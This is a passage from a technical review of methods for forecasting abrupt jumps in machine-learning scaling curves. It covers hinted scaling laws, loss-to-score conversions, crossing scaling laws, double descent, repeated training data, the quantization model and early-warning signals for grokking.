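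That would be a real break in the network's performance, and in the simplest version, where only the best circuit counts, the points before the break would give no information about the second circuit. Hu and colleagues accept this, and warn that performance might depart from any curve fitted to early progress if an unknown, stronger circuit takes over. Their evidence for the explanation is weak. A formula with two circuits has more adjustable constants than a formula with one, so it should fit better even if the explanation is wrong, and they describe their own validation as superficial.

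PassUntil requires many samples when success is rare. At a success rate of one in 100,000, a model must generate 100,000 answers, on average, to produce a single pass. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 passes, or ten million answers to one question. Averaging over many questions reduces this number, but it remains large. The method also works only where guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple-choice tests.

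### Bringing the jump down to smaller models

Snell and colleagues found that finetuning, which is further training on examples of one task, moves the jump to weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They finetuned small models on different amounts of data, recorded where the jump fell each time, and extrapolated to estimate where it would fall with only the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

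Their horizontal axis is pretraining loss, the loss from the general training that precedes any finetuning. The score stays flat until the loss falls to some value E and then rises in a straight line. E depends on the number of finetuning examples D:

E = k·(log D)^α + C

The team estimated k, α and C from checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which scored at or near chance on all four tests: MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They then compared the predicted E with the jump in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) of the observed value.

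To measure how far ahead they could predict the jump, Snell and colleagues removed the later checkpoints step by step until the predictions failed. On MMLU, they could predict it from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the jump. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is slightly generous, because a fit that included more checkpoints narrowly missed. They credit OpenAI with predicting performance from models with 1,000 times less compute, but for abilities that the smaller models already showed.

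A tolerance of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate trial, Snell and colleagues predicted when the LLaMA 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, would start to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They predicted a jump 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, or at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold increase in parameters. Many of the predictions on the four main tests were closer than the tolerance required, but a method could meet this standard and still be wrong by a large part of the lead. The APPS forecast remains unverified because it concerns a model that did not exist.

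In all four main tests the jump had already occurred, and Snell and colleagues compared versions of their formula by how well each recovered it. They did not try the method on a task where larger models stay at chance, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier and leave the model alone. They can show it the first part of a worked solution, or a solution with some of the words masked. A third method, logit mixing, combines the small model's scores for each possible next token with those of a stronger "teacher" model. In all three, a number H sets how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original test.

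With enough help, even models that score near zero on the original test get some questions right, and their accuracy rises smoothly with H. The team fits one S-shaped surface to all the results:

score = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β1·C + β2·H + β3))

Here C is the logarithm of compute or model size, σ is the standard S-curve from 0 to 1, and F, L and A set the floor and the two ends of the curve. The important assumption is that C and H enter as a weighted sum, so a given amount of help is always equivalent to the same multiple of compute. Small models' scores with hints then show the curve that larger models will follow without hints, and setting H = 0 gives the forecast.

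The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 arithmetic operations. Logit mixing, using only the models trained with at most 10^20 operations, predicted the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An S-curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across Delphi and several families of finished models, on GSM8K and two harder tests, the median error was 4.3 points for predictions that used hints and 21 points for those that didn't.

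Forecasting across a thousandfold increase in compute goes far beyond anything in the finetuning study, but it depended on repeated runs. The average error over nine Delphi forecasts was 3.3 points with three seeds at every budget below the largest, and 10.2 points with one seed per budget. The largest model was trained with only one seed, so the variation in its score across seeds is unknown. Near a jump, some runs may succeed and others fail even if they differ only in seed. The two methods that reveal part of a solution also missed by a wide margin when extrapolating more than tenfold, one too low and the other too high, and did well only when averaged.

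The main comparison leaves out any pairing of a test and a model family in which every model scored zero, on the ground that the prediction would be trivial. It is trivial only for someone who already knows the outcome, which a forecaster does not. The excluded cases would show whether the fitted surface predicts a rise where none occurs.

### From loss to score

Loss is easier to extrapolate than a test score, so a forecaster can first predict a large model's loss and then convert it into a score. The conversion assumes that models with the same loss have about the same ability. Snell and colleagues found this to be roughly true in the OpenLLaMA series, where models of different sizes had similar scores at the same pretraining loss, even after finetuning.

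Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, quote a typical conversion formula from earlier work by Gadre and colleagues:

error rate = ε − k·exp(−γ·loss)

The constant ε is the error rate at very high loss. Each equal drop in loss multiplies the improvement over ε by the same factor, so the score can stay close to chance for a long time and then rise quickly, even though the formula has no break.

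Lourie and colleagues reexamined the 46 tasks in Gadre's study and found that only 18, or 39%, followed a smooth and predictable curve of this kind. On the other 28, the score got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, was too noisy, or rose in a sudden breakthrough. They borrow a term from econometrics and call jumps and reversals structural breaks, meaning points where the function that fits one part of a curve no longer fits another. The share of tasks with a break is less than the 61% that failed, because some of those tasks were only noisy or showed no trend.

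The curve for a given task also depended on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text and other documents, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. With loss measured on C4, both groups lay on the same curve. With loss measured on programming code, the C4 models looked much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which group looked better. A likely reason is that loss on code is a poor measure of how well a model handles ordinary prose.

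Small differences in the experiment could matter as much. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study. Lourie and colleagues show three whose trend differed between the two studies, even with the same training and validation text. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study but not in the other, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster with only small models also has a limited range of data, and might wrongly conclude that a task does not improve with scale.

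Lourie and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from small models to large ones is impossible unless a single structure holds across the whole curve. That seems right if the only data are pairs of losses and scores from the small models, but extra information can make a forecast possible. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that every model in the original Delphi series below the largest budgets was near chance on GSM8K, yet Held (2026) still forecast the largest model's score by learning the conversion from loss to score on models from outside the series. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes a similar view of the wider literature, that scores often follow simple power laws within a controlled series of models, but noisy measures and differences between training methods frequently disrupt this pattern.

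### Learning from other training runs

If no single formula fits every task, a program might learn the range of possible curves from examples. Lourie, Hu and Cho tried this with two colleagues in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026). They trained NeuNeu, a network with about 20 million parameters, to predict the later scores of a training run from its early ones.

NeuNeu predicts a range of possible scores for a model at a chosen later point. Its inputs are the model's scores at earlier checkpoints, the amount of compute between them, and the probability the model gives to each token in a 256,000-token sample of text. An average loss would discard most of the information in those probabilities, since two models with the same average can predict different tokens well. The training examples came from public runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

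In the January 2026 version of the paper, NeuNeu was given the first 20% of each test run and predicted the rest. Its mean absolute error over 66 tasks was 2.04 percentage points, compared with 3.29 for logistic curves, which are S-curves that convert average loss into a score. A revised version reports 1.99 and 3.56. The logistic curves had the advantage of being given the true future loss, but unlike NeuNeu they weren't given the test run's early scores. In the revised paper, a version of NeuNeu without the word probabilities achieved about 90% of the reduction in error, so most of the gain came from learning how scores develop over a run.

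In the January tests, LC-PFN, an older program trained on artificial curves, also received the first 20% of each run but did only about as well as the logistic fits. Early scores alone were therefore not enough, and real training runs seem to contain regularities that a general model of learning curves lacks.

The team tested NeuNeu on runs that differed from its training runs. Some had a new seed or new training text, and others came from Pythia, whose models in the January tests had up to 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the team withheld 13 of the 66 tasks from training, and NeuNeu still had a lower error on those tasks than logistic curves fitted directly to them. This is good evidence that NeuNeu can handle unfamiliar models and tasks.

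Michael Hu and colleagues do not report a test on kinds of breaks absent from the training data, or a separate error for runs whose score jumps after the first 20%. Their revised paper includes a one-break BNSL curve as a baseline, but they use it to convert loss into error, so the comparison does not test whether either method can forecast a break in a run.

The average error can't show whether a method predicts jumps, because jumps may be too rare to affect it much. Suppose one curve in twenty jumps by 30 points halfway through the predicted stretch, and a method misses every jump completely. That adds only 0.75 points to its mean error, less than the gap between NeuNeu and the logistic curves. The reported uncertainty has the same weakness. In the revised paper, 77.6% of the true scores fall inside a range meant to hold 80%, but that figure could be the same even if most of the misses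 were at jumps.

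## Can theory locate a break that no data yet show?

A straight scaling curve can conflict with another fact about the network, such as how much text it will have been trained on. If the two become incompatible at a certain scale, the curve must bend at or before that scale, even if every measured point lies on the line. This kind of argument requires a numerical constraint, but not the faint early curvature that a fitted formula relies on.

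### Two laws that cross

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found such a conflict between two of their own fits. They had trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and saw no bend at the upper end of any curve. One of their laws gives the loss, in nats per token, of the best model for a training budget of C petaflop-days (PF-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 arithmetic operations):

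L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Another gives the loss that a large model reaches on D tokens if training stops before the model overfits, which means fitting its training text at the expense of new text:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

Comparing the two laws requires knowing how many tokens the best model is trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute budget C fixes the product of model size and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so little of any extra compute goes to more text. If no text repeats, the model is trained on about 4 × 10^10 · C^0.26 tokens. According to the data law, the lowest loss possible with that much text falls as C^(−0.025). The loss predicted by the compute law falls twice as fast, so it must eventually drop below that minimum.

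| Compute (PF-days) | Tokens read | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss those tokens allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 billion | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 130 billion | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 440 billion | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 100,000 | 800 billion | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 trillion | 1.33 | 1.41 |

The last row is impossible, so at least one of the fitted laws must fail before that point. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warn that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. The table uses their rounded published constants, which put the crossing at about 10^5 PF-days, at the edge of that range.

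The crossing is hard to place because the two lines are nearly parallel. Kaplan and colleagues also derived the compute exponent from a separate fit and got 0.054 instead of 0.050. If the loss at 1 PF-day stays the same, that small difference moves the crossing from about 106,000 PF-days to 22,000.

The contradiction also leaves open what happens at the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case the loss would level off. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found the same contradiction in models of small images and proposed a different outcome. They noticed that a single pass through the data brought larger models closer to the lowest loss the data allowed, so the compute curve might bend at the crossing and then follow the data law.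 For language, the exponent would then fall from 0.050 to about 0.025, rather than to zero.

### What became of the exponents

According to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues revisited the division of compute in 2022 and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion. Tokens would then grow as C^0.5 instead of C^0.26. Putting 0.5 into the calculation above makes the data limit fall as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the compute law, and moves the crossing to about 10^51 PF-days. That figure isn't meaningful in itself, because it mixes exponents from two studies that used different learning-rate schedules, among other differences. But the change shows that the predicted break depended almost entirely on the exponent for token growth.

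Hoffmann and colleagues also used a single formula for the loss, which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, give as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, and E is the floor. The term for model size is always positive, so the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β, the lowest value that D tokens allow, and the contradiction can't arise within this formula.

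To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The run was close to the predicted crossing in compute (about 6,800 PF-days) and tokens, but the model had a fourteenth of the parameters. Chinchilla therefore can't confirm or refute the break that Kaplan and colleagues predicted for much larger models trained on less text. In hindsight, the contradiction they found looks like better evidence of a wrong exponent than of a coming break.

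### The size at which a model can just fit its data

Theory has been more successful at indicating where test error changes direction. In classical statistics, a model that grows too large starts to fit the noise in its training data, and its error on new data rises. In double descent, the error then falls again as the model grows further.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, place the peak in test error near the interpolation threshold, where a model can only just fit its training data. They define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. The peak should come where this number is close to the actual number of training examples. Effective complexity rises with network size and also with training time, so a single network can go through double descent as it trains.

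Their informal explanation is that a model at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit its data, so forcing it to fit a few wrong labels distorts everything else it has learned. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with less distortion.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, at a range of widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Training lasted 4,000 epochs (complete passes through the data). They repeated the experiment after giving up to 20% of the images random wrong labels. The test error had a plateau near the threshold when the labels were correct. Wrong labels turned the plateau into a peak, and adding more of them moved the peak to larger networks. This shift fits the explanation, because a network needs more capacity to memorise arbitrary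 labels. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, a peak appeared even with correct labels.

The threshold is only an approximate guide to the peak. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) finds that the peak comes somewhat before the threshold when training includes shifted and mirrored copies of the images. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) confirms that label noise raises the peak and moves it to larger models, but finds no peak for some combinations of model and task.

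A researcher could use the idea to make a forecast. Suppose that error on new images rises with each larger network while error on the training images approaches zero. The researcher could predict from the training error that the trend will soon reverse, which the test error alone would give no reason to expect. However, Nakkiran and colleagues have no general formula for effective complexity, so the researcher would have to train networks to measure it. They also chose their 10% cutoff for "almost zero" error by rule of thumb, and they can't yet predict how wide the critical region will be.

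In one simple case, the location of the break follows from arithmetic alone. If a network's first layer is random and fixed and only its last layer learns, its effective complexity equals the number of units in the first layer. With 1,000 units, test error should peak at 1,000 training examples, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that the peak follows this rule.

Language models rarely come near the threshold during ordinary training, because one pass through a huge body of text leaves the training loss far above its minimum. Kaplan and colleagues observed no such transition. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is generally absent from studies of language-model scaling, and suggests that early stopping may be the reason. Double descent can appear when text is repeated many times. Muennighoff and colleagues trained three models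 repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, and in all three the loss had risen by epoch 200 and fell again with further training.

### Running out of new text

The supply of text sets a more practical limit. If a developer runs out of new text and repeats the old, each further epoch teaches the model less. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, to measure how quickly the value falls. They replace D in Hoffmann's formula with an effective number of tokens:

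D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of epochs after the first. R* sets how quickly repeats lose value and is about 15 in their fit. D′ can't exceed U·(1 + R*), or about 16 times U, no matter how many epochs follow. The table applies the formula with R* = 15.

| Epochs | Effective tokens, in multiples of U | Value of the next epoch compared with new text |
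|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 36% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 7% |
| 100 | 16.0 | 0.1% |

Muennighoff and colleagues report the same milestones. Up to four epochs, repeated text is almost as good as new text. Returns diminish sharply beyond about 16 epochs, and by 40 epochs further repetition is worthless. Their largest model's loss was only 0.5% higher when trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens than when trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

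A developer with one trillion unique tokens can therefore expect, before training begins, that another epoch will have lost about two-thirds of its value by the time the model has read 16 trillion tokens. The forecast is useful, although the change is spread over a roughly tenfold range of training length. It does not come from theory alone, because the team estimated R* from earlier runs that had already gone far past the bend.

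The formula also leaves out a second change of direction, where more repetition starts to do harm. It assumes that the loss never rises, and the team removed most of the runs in which it rose before fitting the constants. The formula substantially underestimates the final loss of models that read the same text 44 times and whose loss began to rise partway through training. The milestones also vary, and a model with 146 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens did best at 59 epochs, well past the point at which repetition is supposed to be worthless.

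More recent work tries to model these exceptions. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes newer laws that fit the U-shaped loss curves of overfitting, but argues that the lowest loss on such a curve is a better target because it varies less with training settings. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, argue that formulas with separate terms for model size and data are wrong when text repeats, because the two interact. Their formula combines them and fits such experiments substantially better than the older formulas do. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the approach to mixtures in which one kind of text is unlimited and the others are scarce.

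Changing the training method can also move the limit. Xu and colleagues randomly masked parts of the input during training and estimate that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the formula for repeated text to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn by filling in masked words, and finds that diffusion models do better when data are scarce. R* = 15 therefore applies to one way of training, and a developer who trains differently would need a new estimate.

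### A model in which the break can be calculated

Some theories derive the scaling curve from assumptions about the data. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mentions an exactly solvable model by Maloney, Roberts and Sully that yields a joint law for parameters and data, and work by Bahri and colleagues that relates exponents to the structure of the data. The paper's own model is simple enough to show where a curve breaks when one resource runs out.

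The model treats a network's knowledge as a set of separate skills, each either learned or not. The kth most common skill is used in a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)), so a few skills are common and most are rare. The network learns the common ones first. If each skill improves predictions by the same amount on the examples that use it, the loss above the floor after n skills is proportional to n^(−α).

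The number of skills a network learns, n, is the smaller of two limits. If each skill takes up m parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/m skills. The network also learns a skill only if at least τ training examples use it, so with D examples, the second limit is the number of skills whose frequency p is at least τ/D.

Suppose α = 0.4, m = 100 and τ = 1,000. A training set of 49 million examples then supports 1,000 skills. As the network grows, the loss above the floor falls as N^(−0.4) until the network has 100,000 parameters, and then stays flat. With ten times as many examples, the corner comes at about 518,000 parameters. If the training set grows in proportion to the network, the exponent drops from 0.4 to about 0.29 at the corner, and the loss keeps falling.

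The corner in this model is perfectly sharp. Below 100,000 parameters, the losses are identical whether the training set has 49 million examples or 490 million, so no formula fitted to those losses could locate the break. But someone who knew D, m and τ could calculate its position exactly. Real curves probably bend more gradually. The model treats parameters and data as separate limits on learning, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more from the same data.

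### Two skills, one ten times rarer

Each skill has its own threshold under the same rule. Suppose τ is still 1,000, and one in 1,000 training examples uses a common skill while one in 10,000 uses a rare one.

| Training examples | Uses of the common skill | Uses of the rare skill | Skills learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 300 | 30 | neither |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | common |
| 3 million | 3,000 | 300 | common |
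| 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | both |

A researcher whose largest training set has 3 million examples would see no success on the rare skill. But the common skill appeared at 1 million examples, and the rare one occurs a tenth as often, so the researcher could forecast that it will appear at 10 million. If the rare skill needs three times as many uses as the common one, it will not appear until 30 million.

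The overall loss would barely show either event. If learning a skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on each example that uses it, the average loss falls by 0.002 when the network learns the common skill and by 0.0002 when it learns the rare one. Both drops are smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0027 between seeds that *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports for a small model. On a test of the rare skill alone, the network would still go abruptly from failing to passing.

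The spacing between thresholds differs on other axes. A network must first fit all the skills that are more common, so the model size a skill requires depends on its frequency rank. With α = 0.4, a skill that is ten times rarer is about 5.2 times further down the ranking and needs a network about 5.2 times larger. For training steps, Michaud and colleagues assume that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, which gives a factor of ten. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, and proposes a rival, the Domino model, in which loss falls equally fast with steps and parameters. That would reduce the factor for steps to about 5.2 as well.

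Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the task to satisfy the hypothesis.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, most tokens became easier to predict at several model sizes rather than at one. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Some tokens did improve suddenly, but without repeated runs using different seeds, they could not rule out noise. They also grouped tokens that seemed to use the same skill and measured how quickly the groups shrank from the most common skill to the rarest. The exponent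 was −1.24 against an expected −1.08, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They calculated the expected value from six of the seven models, leaving out the largest because it did not fit the power law.

One proposal is to forecast a future ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. For three-digit addition, a search for written sums might give a rough count. For an ability such as planning a large program, it is unclear which passages should count, let alone how many would be enough for a model to learn it.

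### What such a forecast depends on

The most useful constraints involve something that a developer can measure before the run, such as the amount of unique text, or training error if smaller networks are available to measure it on. Developers cannot yet measure the frequency of a complex skill in advance.

Some forecasts are more sensitive than others to errors in the constants. If R* were 20 instead of 15, the ceiling on repeated text would rise by about a third, from 16 to 21 times the unique text. In the calculation from Kaplan and colleagues' constants, changing one exponent by 0.004 moved the crossing by a factor of almost five. Forecasts from crossing lines are therefore least reliable when the slopes are similar. Measuring the losses more precisely helps only if the exponents stay the same at larger scales.

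Theoretical forecasts also assume that developers keep training in the same way. This is a strong assumption, because a predicted limit gives developers a reason to change their methods. They can add data, stop training earlier or divide the compute differently, and the break may then move or never occur. A forecast that prompts such changes can be useful, but its accuracy is harder to check.

Even a sound constraint sets only the latest point at which the curve can break, and gives little indication of whether something else will bend the curve sooner. The second circuit that Hu and colleagues propose, for example, would change the slope without any resource running out, so a calculation based on the supply of data would miss it.

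## Do signals inside a training run give advance warning?

A network may have to build part of a new circuit before the circuit affects its performance. Examining the network's internals might then reveal a coming break that neither the loss curve nor smaller models show. Researchers have tested this mainly on grokking and the formation of induction heads, two abrupt changes that they can reproduce in small networks. Both happen during training, so such a warning concerns a break in one model's training curve.

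### Grokking and induction heads

Most studies of grokking use small tables of arithmetic. In addition modulo 97, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 50 + 60 gives 13. Researchers train the network on part of the table and test it on the rest. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, show a run in which the network had memorised its half of the table by step 300 but did not answer the unseen sums correctly until about step 7,000. For most of the time in between, training accuracy was nearly perfect and test accuracy was low, much as they would have been in a network that never generalised.

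The length of the delay depends on the setup. Networks grok sooner when they train on a larger share of the table. Weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step, also affects the delay. *Omnigrok* (2022) found a milder form of grokking on tasks outside arithmetic, such as recognising handwritten digits. It could almost eliminate grokking by holding the overall size of the parameters fixed. An alarm tuned on one setup may therefore fail on another.

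In a transformer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns, so after A B C A B it predicts C. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks this process into five computations. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token to the next position, so the position of C holds a record that B came before it. When B appears again, a head in a later layer attends to the position whose record matches B and copies the token there, C, to the output. The later head can't make this match until the previous-token head works, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor.

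This copying ability appears abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts its arrival between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the models studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text in a prompt, and the training loss showed a small bump. Olsson and colleagues found the heads that do the copying in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of models with 24 or 40 layers, so monitoring the same layer in every model could miss them.

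### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for early warnings of sudden change for much longer, often by looking for critical slowing down. A system in a stable state returns to it after a small disturbance. Near some tipping points, this tendency to return weakens, so recovery takes longer and the effects of successive disturbances accumulate.

A simple model is

x_(t+1) = φ·x_t + noise

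Here x is the distance from the stable state, φ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later, and the noise is independent at each step with variance σ². If the variance of x has settled at V, then V = φ²V + σ², because the variances of independent terms add. This gives V = σ²/(1 − φ²).

With φ = 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step, and the variance is σ²/0.75, or 1.33σ². With φ = 0.95, a disturbance takes between 13 and 14 steps to halve, and the variance is σ²/0.0975, or about 10.3σ². That is nearly eight times larger, with the same noise variance σ². The correlation between successive values equals φ, so it rises too. Someone measuring variance and correlation in a moving window might see both increase before the system tips.

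A smaller change is much harder to detect, because successive values near a tipping point largely repeat one another. When φ goes from 0.9 to 0.95, the variance roughly doubles. With 200 observations in each window, the standard error of the measured variance is about 31% at φ = 0.9 and 44% at φ = 0.95, so the increase is only about as large as the combined error of the two measurements. In a training run, the variance may also rise because the noise grows, for instance after the learning rate (the size of each training step) changes. The training procedure also makes successive losses correlated whether or not a break is approaching.

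### Transitions that give no such warning

Critical slowing down occurs only if the stable state weakens. If the system is a ball in a valley, φ depends on how steeply the sides rise from the bottom. As the valley flattens, φ approaches 1. But random pushes can also carry the ball into the next valley while the first keeps its shape. φ then stays the same until the ball leaves, so we would not expect either statistic to rise beforehand.

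In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (June 2026), Ersoy and Wiesner proposed that grokking is an escape of this kind, with the pushes coming from computing each training step on a random batch of examples. They trained linear networks with 170 parameters, for which they could calculate where the valleys and ridges lie, on a task with two patterns to learn. From a random start, a network learned both patterns in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a valley where it had learned only one, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other.

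The theory gives the average waiting time τ as

ln τ = ln τ0 + ΔE/T

where ΔE is the effective height of the ridge, τ0 is a constant and T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Halving the learning rate therefore squares the ratio τ/τ0. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate over a tenfold range and found that the formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the waiting time.

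A forecast of the average wait is still a poor forecast for a single run. In the standard theory of such escapes, the chance of escaping in the next epoch doesn't depend on how long the run has already waited. If the average wait is 5,500 epochs, one run in ten escapes within about 580 epochs and one in ten takes more than 12,600. A run that hasn't escaped after 5,000 epochs still has an average of 5,500 to go.

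It is uncertain how far this account applies to ordinary grokking. The researchers deliberately trapped their linear networks, which can't memorise the training examples. In a separate test with only 25 training examples, though, a gap between training and test error appeared and then closed abruptly after about 1,500 epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner also suggest that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. If so, perhaps only some kinds give warning.

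Researchers can also find false warnings if they look only at systems that tipped. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations that die out when they fall below a threshold. Conditions stayed constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but chance alone drove 266 populations to collapse. In many of these, variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse, more than in otherwise identical populations that survived. A population needs a quick series of losses to cross the threshold against the pull of the stable state, and such a series raises both statistics.

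The prosecutor's fallacy here is to confuse how often a warning precedes an event with how often the event follows a warning. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs grok, and a signal appears in all 10 but also in 45 of the others. A study of only the runs that grokked would find the signal in every one, yet only 10 of the 55 alarms, or 18%, would be correct. Boettiger and Hastings point out that replicated experiments avoid this bias because the researcher keeps every run, including those in which nothing happened. Such experiments take little compute with small networks, so it is reasonable to expect them from anyone who proposes a warning signal for grokking.

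### Signals proposed for grokking

Some proposed signals come from the loss. Notsawo and colleagues removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of training loss and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. Across a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, the pattern of oscillation strength looked similar to the pattern of test accuracy at step 10,000. They wanted to save computation by abandoning settings that would never lead to grokking, so the method predicts whether a network will grok but not when. A high learning rate can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking.

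In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measures how the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. The procedure takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting point, and takes the same two steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the step lengths. It is zero if the order makes no difference, and a large value means that the loss surface is strongly curved nearby. The method gives a warning when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial value, a rule Xu had used in earlier work.

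Other signals come from the network's representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each example just before the final layer. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly the representations vary in different directions. If p_k is the share of the variation along direction k, and there are d directions, the normalised entropy is

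H = −Σ p_k·log p_k / log d

The measure equals 1 when the variation is the same in every direction and 0 when it is all in one direction. The reported threshold for modular arithmetic is 0.609, which in a layer with 128 directions corresponds to variation spread evenly over about 19 of them.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses a simpler ratio, the average squared distance between the centres of different answer classes divided by the average squared spread within a class. The ratio rises when examples with the same answer move closer together and those with different answers move apart. The method raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

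*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) uses the gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, to simulate cascades in which large values spill over to other parameters. If the largest cascade grows as N^D, where N is the number of parameters, then D is the cascade dimension.

| Signal | Runs with the event | Lead | Runs without the event |
|---|---|---|---|
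| Early loss oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | A grid of training settings | Signal from steps 1–400, outcome at step 10,000 | Settings that had not generalised by step 10,000 |
| Commutator defect (Xu) | Early alarm in 11 of 12 runs on SCAN and 15 of 15 on Dyck; 43 runs in an earlier fit for modular arithmetic | 600–1,600 steps in modular arithmetic | Networks trained without weight decay |
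| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | 10 of 10 | 1,020 steps on average | Simpler networks in which entropy fell but grokking did not follow |
| ILDR (Golwala) | 8 of 8 | 950 steps on average | None among the eight seeds |
| Cascade dimension (Wang) | Networks of six widths | 100–200 epochs | Runs that did not grok within the training budget |

The SCAN task is to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and the Dyck task is to track how deeply brackets are nested.

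All eight ILDR runs grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, so a fixed alarm at step 4,000 would also have come before grokking in every run, by 1,100 steps on average. The ILDR signal still gives some information about timing, since adding 950 steps to each alarm predicts the grokking step with a typical error of 250 steps, compared with about 470 steps for always predicting the average, step 5,100. Golwala chose the threshold on a separate seed before the test, but no run failed to grok, so the false alarm rate can't be measured.

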